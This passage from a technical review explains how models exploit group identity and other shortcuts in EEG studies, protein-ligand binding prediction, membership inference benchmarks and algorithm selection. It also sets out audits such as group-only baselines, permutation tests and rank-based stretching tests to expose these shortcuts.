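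Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, who created the original dataset, disputed this in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They accepted that slow activity had inflated their result but reported about 50% accuracy after filtering it out. They also ran a classifier on recordings made while participants looked at a blank screen between blocks. If drift were responsible, the classifier should assign these recordings to the class shown just before or after, but it did so only slightly more often than chance. They argued that Li's participants would have tired in sessions of over 23 minutes without breaks, which would increase the drift.

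The blank-screen result suggests that the original recordings contain less drift than Li's. But it doesn't show that the remaining 50% comes from seeing the photographs, because the test recordings still share blocks with the training ones. Filtering doesn't reliably remove the traces of a block, since one network still scored 47.7% on Li's data with arbitrary labels after filtering. When Palazzo and colleagues themselves showed photographs in random order, accuracy with the correct labels was at chance.

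In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues then tested whether more data would help. They showed one person 40,000 photographs in random order over about half a year. The best of eight classifiers reached 7.0% accuracy, well short of the earlier claims but significantly above the 2.5% expected from guessing. EEG therefore carries some information about the class of a photograph.

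*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) advises researchers to split data by session, block or person. The original dataset cannot be split by block within a person, because each class has only one block, and holding it out would leave no examples of that class to learn from. The experimenter has to break the link between class and block when recording the data, by randomising the order of the trials.

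*Brain-Gen* (2025) still uses the old dataset, with its original splits, to reconstruct what people saw. To prevent leakage, it cuts each recording into shorter pieces only after splitting the data. This keeps all pieces of a recording in the same split, but recordings from the same block can still end up in different splits.

Recent work has found the same problem in auditory attention decoding, where a model uses EEG to tell which of two voices a person is listening to. The person usually attends to the same side for a whole trial, so recognising the trial reveals the answer. *CoupleFlow* (2026) reports that this inflates accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points, whereas reusing stories across training and test trials adds at most 2.0 points when whole trials are held out. The pattern of errors can also suggest that a model is recognising the source. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging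 motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a dataset with a separate block for each letter, in which a classifier tended to confuse neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not only letters with similar shapes. If the blocks were in alphabetical order, the classifier may have been detecting when each letter was recorded.

Randomising the order does not help if the same pictures appear in both training and test data. In *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025) examined a dataset in which ten people each saw 72 pictures 72 times. The task was to identify which of six categories a picture belonged to. Of 19 papers on this task, 18 tested models on pictures from the training data, so a model could succeed by recognising the brain's response to a particular picture. Kilgallen and colleagues tested each trained model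 on both familiar and new pictures, and estimate that the published models' accuracy was too high by between 4.46% and 7.42%. The models could also learn to predict meaningless categories, which the researchers created by relabelling the pictures arbitrarily.

Large EEG models trained on many datasets can also recognise where a recording came from. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested five of them on a Western and a Korean dataset, and the dataset could be identified almost perfectly from the internal representations of all five. As with the network that could identify the hospital, this shows that the cue is available but not that a model uses it for diagnosis.

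### Molecules with one-sided records

Drug developers want to predict whether a small molecule, called a ligand, will bind to a protein. The training data come from databases of laboratory results, which don't cover all molecules evenly. In the data behind DeepPurpose, a family of deep-learning models for this task, 3,084 of the 10,416 ligands had only positive records and 6,539 had only negative ones. A model could therefore do well by remembering which ligands usually bind, without learning why they bind.

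Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, measured this with a molecule's degree ratio:

degree ratio = positive records / (positive records + negative records)

The ratio is the share of a ligand's or protein's records that are positive, so a ligand with one positive and two negative records has a ratio of 0.33. Popularity in link prediction depends on how many links a node has, whereas this ratio also depends on how many of the results were positive. For proteins, the ratio's rank correlation with DeepPurpose's predictions was 0.94.

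In ordinary cross-validation, DeepPurpose and a model that used only the numbers of positive and negative records both had an AUC of 0.86. The researchers then separated the test pairs by whether the training data included their molecules.

| Test pairs | DeepPurpose | Record counts only |
|---|---|---|
| Known protein, known ligand | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| New protein, known ligand | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| New protein, new ligand | 0.61 | 0.50 |

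When only the proteins were held out, models could still predict the answer from the ligands' records. The record counts became useless only when both molecules were new. DeepPurpose may have learned a little chemistry, since it still scored 0.61 in that case, although the result varied considerably between folds.

In another test, Chatterjee and colleagues randomly reassigned the chemical structures and protein sequences but left each molecule's binding records unchanged. This should have ruined DeepPurpose's predictions if the model had relied on chemistry, but its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, so it was using the structures mainly to identify the molecules.

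Models that predict how strongly two molecules bind have a similar weakness. In *Predicting or Pretending*, Yang, Shen and Huang (2020) studied PDBbind, a collection of binding measurements with three-dimensional structures. A neural network's predictions had a squared correlation of 0.73 with the measurements. Networks given only one of the molecules, the ligand, did about as well, even though binding depends on how the two fit together.

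Chatterjee and colleagues' system, AI-Bind, tries to repair this in two ways. It learns to represent molecules from large chemical and protein libraries without binding results, and it balances each molecule's positive and negative records. To find enough negatives, it treats a protein and a ligand as non-binding if they are far apart in the network of known bindings. When both the protein and the ligand were new, AI-Bind had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for DeepPurpose trained on the same balanced data.

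This is a real improvement on that test, but many of the test negatives were also chosen because they were far apart in the network. Distant pairs may belong to unrelated chemical families, which could make them easier to recognise than ordinary non-binders. Simulations of how the molecules fit together are not decisive either. Of the 84 top predictions simulated, 74 counted as binding, but the threshold was so lenient that at least half of the lowest-ranked pairs also passed.

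### Was this text in the training data?

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data. Copyright holders could use one to show that a company trained on their work, and evaluators could use one to detect contamination. To test an attack, researchers need *members*, which were in the training data, and *non-members*, which were not. Developers often don't disclose their training data, so researchers commonly treat older texts as members and texts written after the model was trained as non-members.

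In that case, the date reveals the answer. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested eight such datasets with "blind" classifiers, which never use the model under attack. These partial-input baselines beat the best published result on all eight. The table shows five of the datasets, with scores giving the share of members detected when the method wrongly flags 1% of non-members (5% for WikiMIA).

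| Dataset | What gave members away | Best attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages from before 2017 or after 2023) | Dates and vocabulary | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Format of the added preface | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers, all earlier ones against one later month | Years of the works cited | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Characters that a translation program rarely produces | 2.5% | 8.9% |
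| Research papers from two consecutive months | Slight changes in vocabulary | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Some of these datasets were attempts to fix the problem. The Gutenberg dataset matched books by publication year, but the website had changed its preface at some point, for example by replacing links ending in ".htm" with ".html". In LAION-MI, the non-members were captions translated into English, so they lacked the occasional Russian letter or unusual space found in the members. The two groups looked alike on average, but a few captions revealed which group they came from.

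On the other three datasets, the blind classifiers beat the best attacks by smaller margins, between 0.3 and 3.4 points of AUC on a scale of 100. On BookMIA, a set of book excerpts, the blind classifier scored 91.4 and the best attack 88.0, but the classifier relied partly on recognising authors. Its score fell to 80.3 when Das and colleagues kept each author's books on one side of the split.

A model probably predicts text about recent events less well because its training data doesn't cover them, and an attack that relies on poor prediction would then flag the text as a non-member. The attack could also detect some genuine trace of training, but a test on these datasets can't separate the two effects. When researchers narrowed the date gap to consecutive months, the best attack detected 2.5% of members, not much above the 1% expected from guessing.

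Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers divided the data at random before training. The Pile, a public text collection, has an official test set chosen this way, and the DataComp projects trained models on random samples of much larger pools. If the developers then filtered the training sample, for instance by quality, the researcher has to apply the same filter to the non-members. Random splitting prevents a text's date or format from predicting whether it is a member. Showing photographs in random order serves the same purpose in EEG experiments.

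## Which baselines and permutation tests reveal the leak?

Researchers can check an existing benchmark for shortcuts without collecting new data. They need each instance's features, its group and every candidate's performance on it. If instances are grouped in several ways, such as by patient and by hospital, each grouping needs its own check. No single check is conclusive. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* applies several such controls to brain recordings and warns that each "narrows one interpretation" without excluding all the others.

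### Compare the score with a ladder of baselines

The first step is to place the candidate's score among those of predictors whose information is known exactly. For a benchmark about ranking or selection, a useful ladder has five rungs:

- random order
- the single best, or the mean ranks if the task is to predict a full ranking
- a group-only baseline, whose sole input is the group's name
- deliberately uninformative features, given to the same learning algorithm as the real ones
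- the oracle

The group-only baseline matters most, because its score is what a predictor could get by recognising groups perfectly and learning nothing else. A candidate's share of that gain is

share = (error of single best − error of candidate) / (error of single best − error of group-only baseline)

The table applies this to the errors that Petelin and Cenikj reported for ranking five optimisers on new copies of familiar functions.

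| Predictor | Pairwise ranking error | Share of the gain from the function's name |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.50 | −80% |
| Mean ranks | 0.30 | 0% |
| Uninformative features | 0.13 | 68% |
| Landscape features | 0.10 | 80% |
| Name of the function | 0.05 | 100% |
| Oracle | 0 | 120% |

The landscape features achieve 80% of the gain that comes from knowing only the function's name, and the uninformative features achieve 68%, so recognising functions could account for either score. Only a score above 100% would require information beyond the name, and this benchmark leaves little room for one because knowing the name already removes all but 0.05 of the error.

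Health researchers often leave out the group-only baseline. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, reviewed studies that used phones and other sensors to predict people's mood or stress over time. About 77% of the studies did not compare their algorithm with a baseline that always guesses each person's usual state. In the data DeMasi and colleagues analysed, this baseline explained over 80% of the variance in some mood measures.

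There can be more than one sensible group-only baseline. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* compares simple guesses on seven sets of health questionnaires. A person's most recent answer was the best guess on four of them, and the average of their past answers was best on the other three. These guesses sometimes matched or beat untuned machine-learning models. An auditor should therefore try several group-only baselines and use the training data to choose the strongest.

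The uninformative features should match the real ones in number, since a larger set makes groups easier to identify. When a neural network produces the features, the matching baseline is the same network with random weights. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* includes this comparison for REVE, a large network trained on brain recordings. In a task that separated healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, the trained network's features had an average AUC of 0.570, and the random network's had 0.667. On seizure detection, the trained network's features had 0.793 and the random network's had 0.691. Training therefore helped with seizure detection, though the trained network's lead over simple hand-made features (0.739) was too uncertain to rule out a tie.

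The oracle should have the same evaluation budget as a real selector. Tanaka and colleagues give their selector 500 function evaluations to compute features and 10,000 to run the chosen optimiser. The single best needs no features, so it gets all 10,500. Their oracle also spends 500 evaluations on features, so it can lose to the single best on some functions even though it always chooses correctly. Without that deduction, the gap between the single best and the oracle would include gains that no selector using features could achieve.

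### Predict the group from the features

The second step is to train a classifier to predict each instance's group from its features. If it does no better than chance, the score probably doesn't come from recognising groups, although a more powerful classifier might succeed. If it does well, a predictor could use the features to recognise groups, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

Testing whether features identify the group sometimes requires a higher baseline than random guessing, because features that reveal only the target also help to identify the group. Suppose that 24 functions fall into eight sets of three, and all functions in a set have the same ranking of optimisers. A feature that revealed only the correct ranking would identify the function a third of the time, compared with 4% for random guessing. Accuracy therefore has to exceed 33% to show that the features reveal more about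 the function than its ranking.

In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) applied this stricter comparison to systems that predict a person's emotion from brain recordings made while the person watches a video. The datasets' designers assigned each video an emotion label, so a system that recognises the video can infer the label, even for a person it has never seen. One dataset has 15 videos, five for each of three emotions. Random guessing would identify the video 6.7% of the time, and knowing only the emotion would raise that to 20%. A simple classifier trained on the systems' internal features identified the video 40% to 44% of the time.

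On another dataset, with 28 videos and nine emotions, a predictor that knew only the emotion could identify the video 33% of the time. One system's features identified it 25% of the time, about seven times the rate expected from guessing. Because 25% is below 33%, this result gives no evidence that the features contain more than the emotion.

The auditor can then train a selector on one feature at a time and check whether the features that identify groups best also produce the best selectors. Petelin and Cenikj found this pattern under an instance-wise split, but useful features could produce it too. If the auditor repeats the comparison with whole groups held out and the best group identifiers lose their advantage, recognition becomes the more likely explanation. With only a couple of dozen groups, though, these held-out scores may be too noisy to show a clear pattern.

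### Shuffle the labels between groups

A permutation test goes further by measuring how much recognition raises the actual learning algorithm's score. Chaibub Neto and colleagues designed one for medical data in which each person contributes many records. They use the term *identity confounding* for when a model recognizes people instead of the disease.

Their test works as follows:

1. Divide the records at random into training and test data, and keep this division throughout.
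2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, so that all of a person's records get the same new diagnosis.
3. Train a new classifier on the shuffled training data and score it against the shuffled diagnoses in the test data.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, for example 1,000.

The resulting scores form the permutation null. The table shows one shuffle for eight people with two records each, one for training and one for testing. The middle column follows an example in the paper. The last column is an invented shuffle that ignores which person each record belongs to.

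| Person | Real diagnosis | Shuffled by person (training / test) | Shuffled by record (training / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ill | Ill / ill | Ill / healthy |
| 2 | Ill | Healthy / healthy | Healthy / healthy |
| 3 | Ill | Healthy / healthy | Ill / ill |
| 4 | Ill | Ill / ill | Healthy / ill |
| 5 | Healthy | Ill / ill | Ill / ill |
| 6 | Healthy | Healthy / healthy | Ill / healthy |
| 7 | Healthy | Healthy / healthy | Healthy / healthy |
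| 8 | Healthy | Ill / ill | Healthy / ill |

When labels are shuffled by person, half of the people who are really ill are labelled "healthy", so signs of the disease no longer help. But a classifier that recognises people and repeats their training label still gets all eight test records right. When labels are shuffled by record, it gets only four right. An ordinary permutation test, which shuffles by record, would therefore make recognition look like a real signal.

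The centre of the null distribution shows how well the learning algorithm can score when the labels have nothing to do with the disease. The position of the real score within that distribution shows whether the real diagnoses were any easier to predict than arbitrary ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as well as the real diagnoses, so a small p-value is evidence that the classifier has learned more than how to recognise individual people.

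In the smartphone voice recordings described earlier, from 22 people with and without Parkinson's disease, the real score fell near the middle of the null distribution. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017), a more technical account of the method, reports a real AUC of 0.952, a null median of 0.954 and a p-value of 0.58. Even an AUC this high is therefore no evidence that the classifier had learned anything about Parkinson's.

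The same researchers also analysed data from a screen-tapping task. The null distribution was again far above 0.5, but the real score lay in its upper tail (p = 0.014). The tapping classifier could recognise people and had apparently also learned something about the disease. When the test kept each person's records together, the p-value was 0.055, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

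### When the real score cannot beat the null

The study of children's movements mentioned earlier applied the same test to 1,600 recordings of 20 children with autism and 20 without. Under an instance-wise split, classifiers got every diagnosis right, just as they had identified every child. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* reports that every score in the null distribution was above 50% and that the real score did not differ significantly from that distribution (p = 0.17).

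The movements do contain some information about autism. When the researchers kept each child's recordings together, accuracy fell to 75% but was still significantly above chance. The permutation test did not detect this difference because recognizing individual children was enough for a perfect score. The real score was 100%, so about 17% of the shuffles must have reached 100% too, and no real signal could have scored higher.

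Two further results support the view that the instance-wise classifiers relied on recognising individual children. First, they had perfect accuracy with only four children in the data. A classifier should need many children to learn about autism, but not to recognise the children it was trained on. Under the group-wise split, accuracy was at chance with four or ten children in the training data, rose to 61% with 20 and reached 75% with 39. Second, a classifier whose settings were tuned using an instance-wise split scored 58% on children it had not seen, which was not significantly better than chance, compared with 75% after group-wise tuning.

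### What the shuffle can miss

A null above 0.5 doesn't prove that a classifier relies on recognising individuals. In one simulation by Chaibub Neto and colleagues, people differed only by diagnosis, yet the median of the null was 0.55. Among the eight people in the table, for example, a shuffle might leave three of the four ill people labelled "ill", and therefore three of the four healthy people labelled "healthy". Signs of the disease would then match the shuffled labels for six of the eight people, in both the training and the test data. The labels would be just as predictable after a shuffle that reversed most of them. The distance between the null and 0.5 therefore doesn't measure exactly how much recognition inflated the real score.

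Even when the result is significant, the classifier may have learned something other than the illness that differs between the ill and the healthy. If the ill people are older, a classifier that detects age will beat the null. Chaibub Neto and colleagues avoided this by matching participants by age and including only men. Their test also assumes each person has one label, so it doesn't directly apply to activity recognition, where everyone walks, sits and climbs stairs, or to a disease whose severity changes between recordings.

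With few groups, the test may be unable to give a small p-value. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, give the number of distinct shuffles. For B groups, of which B₁ have the first label and B₂ the second, it is

B! / (B₁! × B₂!)

If four of eight people are ill, there are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to assign the labels, including the real one, so the p-value can't be below 1/70, or about 0.014. The four walkers in the earlier example allow only six assignments, so even a perfect result could not be significant at the usual 5% level. With 22 people, half of them ill, there are 705,432 assignments, and a random sample of them is enough.

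The classifier has to be retrained after every shuffle. Comparing shuffled labels with the original classifier's predictions is much faster, but that classifier never trained on the shuffled labels, so the null distribution doesn't include the effect of recognition. Korkmaz (2026), describing the leakage-detection package *bioLeak*, notes that this faster test can't separate a genuine signal from a leak. It also produced false alarms in 6% to 10.5% of simulated datasets with neither signal nor leak, compared with the intended 5%. The package retrains by default.

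Any other step that uses the labels also has to be repeated after each shuffle. In one of Korkmaz's examples, adding each person's average label as a feature raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.92, even though the test data came from new people. If an auditor computed those averages only once, from the real labels, they would no longer match the labels after shuffling, so the null AUC would fall to about 0.5 and the leak would look like a real signal. Recomputing the averages after each shuffle would raise the null AUC too, which would expose the leak.

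### Measure the chance level

Chaibub Neto and colleagues say that the null distribution is always centred on 0.5 when the split keeps each person's records together. That is true if people are the only thing the training and test data share and the rest of the procedure is sound. Xu and Plataniotis found an exception when they shuffled the training labels of three emotion-recognition systems and tested the systems on new people. With two emotions to choose from, the systems should have scored 50%, but they scored about 55% on familiar videos and 58% to 62% on new ones.

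The cause was that each system trained over many passes through the data and kept the version that scored best on the test data. Choosing the luckiest of many useless versions gives a score above chance, especially when the test set is small. A null that scores above chance under a group-wise split is therefore a sign that information is still leaking from the test data, or that the training and test data share another kind of group.

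The null can also score below chance. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026), shuffled labels gave an average accuracy of 49.1% on two-way tasks within one person's data and 49.99% on tasks that crossed people. The shortfall is small, but testing real scores against a null that is too low makes chance results look significant too often. The study therefore used other tests to decide whether accuracy was above chance, and used the shuffles only to check whether its procedure created a false signal.

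### Adapt the test to rankings

In algorithm selection, each instance is labeled with the performance of several candidate algorithms instead of a single diagnosis. To adapt the test, an auditor can treat these numbers as one unit, a *performance vector*, and swap all the vectors of one group with those of another while leaving the features in place. The auditor then retrains the selector and scores it against the swapped vectors.

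Suppose that three functions have equal numbers of instances, and three optimisers rank the same way on every instance of a function.

| Function | Real ranks of A, B and C | Ranks after one shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Valley | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ridge | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 |

A selector that can identify the bowl can still learn which ranking now belongs to it, but whatever makes A suitable for bowls no longer helps. Moving whole vectors also keeps every instance's ranking valid, with one first place, one second and one third, and leaves the mean ranks at 1.33 for A, 2 for B and 2.67 for C. Shuffling each optimiser's results separately would produce invalid rankings, and swapping the optimisers' names at random would change the mean ranks.

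Because the shuffle preserves the mean ranks, a selector that learns nothing from the features can still predict the order A, B, C everywhere. This order gets one of the three pairs wrong on the valley, one on the ridge and none on the bowl. The chance level is therefore an average pairwise ranking error of 2/9, or 0.22, rather than 0.5, both before and after the shuffle. In Petelin and Cenikj's data the corresponding level is 0.30, the error of the mean ranks. A learning algorithm may do slightly worse than this on useless features because it fits some of their noise.

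The groups need to be the same size. Winkler and colleagues allow two blocks of data to be swapped only if they match in size and internal structure. Suppose the valley had 20 instances and the other two functions had ten each, and an auditor gave every instance the ranking newly assigned to its function. The error of the order A, B, C would fall from 0.25 to 0.17, only because the ranking it gets completely right had moved to the largest group. The BBOB functions in Petelin and Cenikj's experiment have 15 instances each, so they meet this condition. Datasets of queries for testing language-model routers usually differ in size, so an auditor would first draw an equal number of queries from each.

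If the test were run on the model that was given only the function's name, the null distribution would be centred on about 0.05, the same as the real error, because exchanging rankings between functions only changes which ranking goes with which name. The test would correctly show no evidence that the model does more than recognise the function.

The result for the landscape features is harder to predict, and Petelin and Cenikj did not report such a test. Suppose that a selector identifies the function 90% of the time and has an error of 0.05 when it does. When it confuses two functions with similar landscapes, the optimisers may rank similarly on both, giving an error of 0.15. After the shuffle, the confused functions have unrelated rankings, and the error might be 0.40. The real error would be 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.06, and the null would be centred on 0.085. A real error clearly below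 the null would be evidence that similar landscapes have similar rankings, at least among these 24 functions. But if the selector never confused two functions, the real error would not be below the null, and the test would fail to detect the relationship, as it did with the children's movements.

### Shuffle within groups

An auditor can also shuffle the performance vectors only within each group. The selector can then still learn which candidates suit each group, but not which suit an individual instance. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes this within-block exchange from whole-block exchange, in which groups change places as units.

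A selector that scores better on the real data than after this shuffle has learned something about differences within groups. A language-model router that does so would be using more than the dataset's name to choose a model, though the extra information might be only the type of question.

The within-group shuffle is especially simple for translation metrics, because the auditor can keep the metric's scores and shuffle only the human ones. For the metric that reads only the source sentence, the shuffle would not change the pooled correlation of 0.54 for Chinese to English. For any other metric, the pooled correlation that remains after the shuffle comes from differences between sentences.

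### Report scores within groups and on new groups

The last step is to publish two scores alongside the usual one. The first measures how much a predictor improves on the group-only baseline within each group. DeMasi and colleagues call their version *user lift*:

user lift = error of guessing the person's usual state − error of the model

Suppose two people report their stress every day. One averages 2 and the other 8, and on any day each is one point above or below their average. Guessing the overall average of 5 gives a root-mean-square error of √(3² + 1²), or 3.16. A model with an error of 1.1 cuts this by 65% and has an R² of 0.88. Guessing each person's own average gives an error of 1, so the user lift is −0.1. The model is slightly worse than this constant guess for predicting how a person's stress changes from day to day.

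The equivalent for a selector is to compare it, within each group, with the candidate that did best on that group's training instances. The average improvement should come with an error margin based on the number of groups, not the number of instances. Listing the improvement for each group shows whether the average improvement comes from just one or two groups.

The second score comes from a group-wise split, and it can differ greatly from the instance-wise score. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) compares two evaluations on the same recordings from people with high or low chronic stress. An earlier study had recordings of the same people in both the training and the test data, and reported an accuracy of up to 90%. When Lin and colleagues kept each person's recordings in either the training or the test data, eight models scored 43% to 50%. The 90% was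 the best of four random splits, and the worst gave 67%, so part of the difference comes from selecting the best result.

As with the landscape features, a poor score on new groups may only mean there were too few groups to learn from. A good score isn't conclusive either. Lin and colleagues point out that stable personal traits may happen to correlate with the label in a particular set of people. The stress data come from only 17 people, so such a coincidence would not be surprising. Shuffling the labels between people under the group-wise split tests for chance correlations, but not for a trait such as age that is consistently linked to the label because of how participants were recruited.

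The data may also contain a second kind of group that the split does not keep separate. Xu and Plataniotis tested one emotion-recognition system on new people and found an accuracy of 82% on videos that were in the training data and 61% on videos that were not. With shuffled training labels, accuracy was 55% on the training videos and 60% on the new ones, because the test set of new videos was smaller, which made it easier to pick a version that scored well by luck. They corrected for this difference, which increased the estimated drop in accuracy on new videos from 21 points to 26. Across all the systems and datasets, the corrected drop ranged from 2 to 44 points. The correction assumes that picking a lucky version helps equally with real and shuffled labels, which may not be true, but the uncorrected 21-point drop does not depend on this assumption.

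### How to read the results

In the table, "better" means lower error or higher accuracy, and "chance" means the single best or mean-rank baseline for selection or ranking tasks.

| Pattern of results | Most that it supports |
|---|---|
| No better than the single best under an instance-wise split | The features show no benefit even on familiar groups |
| Between the single best and the group-only baseline | Recognising groups could explain the score, but so could useful knowledge |
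| Better than the group-only baseline and the within-group shuffle | The predictor has learned about differences within groups, unless labels have leaked |
| Features identify groups no better than the target alone would | There is no evidence of recognition beyond the target, though a stronger classifier might find some |
| Null from shuffling groups is near chance, and the real score is much better | Recognition does not explain the score, but another difference between the classes might |
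| Null is much better than chance, and the real score lies inside it | The score is no evidence of anything beyond recognition, but a real signal may be hidden, especially near a perfect score |
| Null is much better than chance, and the real score is better still | Groups are recognisable, and the features also have some relation to the real target |
| Null is better than chance under a group-wise split | The procedure uses the test data, or the two sets share another kind of group |
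| Good under an instance-wise split, near chance under a group-wise one | The result does not carry over to new groups, perhaps because there were too few to learn from |
| Good under a group-wise split, with the null at chance | The result carries over to new groups from the same source |

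## Can changing what the task ignores expose a shortcut?

An auditor can also look for a shortcut by changing parts of the test instances that don't affect the correct answer. If the task is to tell huskies from wolves, for example, the auditor can paint over the snow behind a husky. If the model's score falls after such changes, the model was using irrelevant information.

Software engineers have used this idea since 1998 under the name *metamorphic testing*. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that it can find faults without anyone knowing the correct output. For example, if a program gives different results for the squares of 7 and −7, at least one result must be wrong.

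### The Rubber Ruler Test

Tanaka and colleagues applied the idea to choosing optimisation algorithms. Their test relies on the fact that stretching a function's heights unevenly, as though measuring them with a rubber ruler, doesn't affect optimisers such as CMA-ES that use only the order of the heights. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on ordinary instances to predict the optimisers' performance from landscape features.
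2. For each test instance, draw a random increasing curve and pass all the heights through it.
3. Run the optimisers again on the stretched instances to obtain the correct answers.
4. Recompute the features from the same sample points and score the model.

Suppose a sample has heights of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the curve squares them. The new heights are 0, 0.04, 0.25 and 1. Their order is the same, but their mean falls from 0.43 to 0.32, so a model that uses the mean may change its prediction.

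The actual curves are more irregular. Each one maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and has the form

ψ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(s(u)) du / ∫₀¹ exp(s(u)) du

where s is a random smooth function. The exponential is always positive, so the curve always rises and two heights can never change places.

In the main experiment, a neural network predicted how often a version of CMA-ES would beat Adaptive Nelder–Mead. Both optimisers use only the order of the heights. Tanaka and colleagues used the 24 BBOB functions in ten dimensions, with an instance-wise split into 2,400 training instances and 240 test instances. They computed 59 landscape features from 500 points per instance. Thirty-six of the features depend only on the locations of the points or the order of their heights, so stretching can't change them.

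The stretching did not change the correct answers. Each optimiser ran 31 times on each test instance, and none of the 14,880 runs ended differently after the stretching. The table shows how well the network predicted the result with different features.

| Features | R², original instances | R², stretched instances |
|---|---|---|
| All 59, from heights | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 invariant features | 0.45 | 0.45 |
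| All 59, from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| From both heights and ranks | 0.85 | 0.25 |

After the stretching, the network with all 59 features did worse than a network with only the 36 invariant ones, even though it had those 36 too. Four more sets of random curves lowered its R² further, to between −0.04 and 0.13. Random forests and XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, fell from 0.83 to 0.17, so the problem isn't specific to neural networks.

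The features already came from heights rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *Improving Automated Algorithm Selection by Advancing Fitness Landscape Analysis* (2023) had recommended this rescaling and proved that it stops features from changing when someone shifts all the heights or multiplies them by a constant. Features can still change when the heights are stretched unevenly.

### What the drop measures

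The drop of 0.62 combines what the shortcut added to the original score with the harm it did on the stretched instances. A network given only ranks reached 0.66, so using the heights themselves added about 0.19 on the original instances. On the stretched instances, using them lowered the score by 0.43 compared with using ranks.

Tanaka and colleagues give a formula for this harm. Take a predictor's average output over all values of the shortcut feature, with the core feature held fixed. If the shortcut feature adds no information in deployment, then

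expected squared error = squared error of the averaged prediction + variance caused by the shortcut

Suppose the correct answer is 0.6, and the prediction is 0.5 or 0.9 depending on an irrelevant feature. If both cases are equally likely, the average prediction is 0.7 and the mean squared error is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05. Always predicting 0.7 would remove the reliance on the shortcut and reduce the error to 0.01, so the shortcut accounts for the other 0.04.

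The formula requires the shortcut feature to be completely uninformative in deployment. The 23 features that change under stretching don't meet this condition as a whole, because they also contain some information about the order of the heights. The heights of real functions may also be correlated with the ranking of the optimisers, but stretching happens in practice. For instance, an engineer can choose to minimise a design's error or the logarithm of that error. The choice doesn't affect an optimiser that uses only the order, and it shouldn't change which optimiser a model recommends.

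### Ranks and stretched training copies

One remedy is to replace each height with its rank before computing the features. Heights of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and so do their squares, so squaring the heights doesn't change the features. Using ranks lowers the score on the original instances, so someone choosing features by their ordinary held-out score would reject ranks.

Giving the network both the heights and the ranks avoids that drawback but doesn't solve the problem, because the network still relies on the heights even though it has all the information the rank-based network has.

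Another remedy, *data augmentation*, adds a stretched copy of each training instance. The copies have different heights but the same correct answer, which should make the heights less useful to the learner. Tanaka and colleagues tested this with four kinds of stretching that they had not used in training. The table gives the R² without and with the added copies.

| Features | Original, without | Original, with | Stretched, without | Stretched, with |
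|---|---|---|---|---|
| From heights | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| From ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| From both | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

With augmentation, the combined features did about as well as ranks on the stretched instances and still did better on the original ones, though the lead of 0.69 over 0.66 is too small to be certain.

Doubling the data does not by itself explain the gain. When the researchers added 2,400 new, unstretched instances, the network that used heights scored only 0.23 on the stretched test. The same instances raised the rank-based network's score to 0.74, higher than any score achieved with augmentation. For optimisers that use only the order, it may be better to compute features from ranks and spend the extra effort on new instances.

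### Optimisers that use the heights themselves

Ranks are a good input only if the optimisers use nothing but the order of points. SHADE and L-SHADE, two versions of differential evolution, choose between points by their order but use the sizes of improvements to adjust their settings. The results for this pair were still similar to the earlier ones. Stretching lowered the R² from 0.77 to 0.20 when the inputs were heights, but only from 0.62 to 0.61 when they were ranks.

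Stretching does change how BOBYQA and Dual Annealing search, because BOBYQA fits a curved surface to the heights and Dual Annealing takes into account how much worse a new point is before accepting it. The correct answers for these two optimisers therefore change too. After the stretching, every set of features had an R² of −0.80 or lower. This is not evidence of a shortcut, because the models failed to follow a real change in the correct answers.

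Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the optimisers. For this pair, adding stretched copies to the training data lowered the R² of rank-based predictions on the original instances from 0.63 to 0.33. An instance and its stretched copy have identical ranks but different correct answers, so no model that uses only ranks can get both right.

### A smaller effect on the choice of optimiser

Tanaka and colleagues also trained selectors to choose among all six optimisers, and measured how often the chosen optimiser beat the single best one, counting ties as half a win. A selector with perfect predictions would have won about 75% of the time.

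| Features | Wins, original instances | Wins, stretched instances |
|---|---|---|
| From heights | 70% | 60% |
| From ranks | 65% | 62% |
| From both | 70% | 60% |

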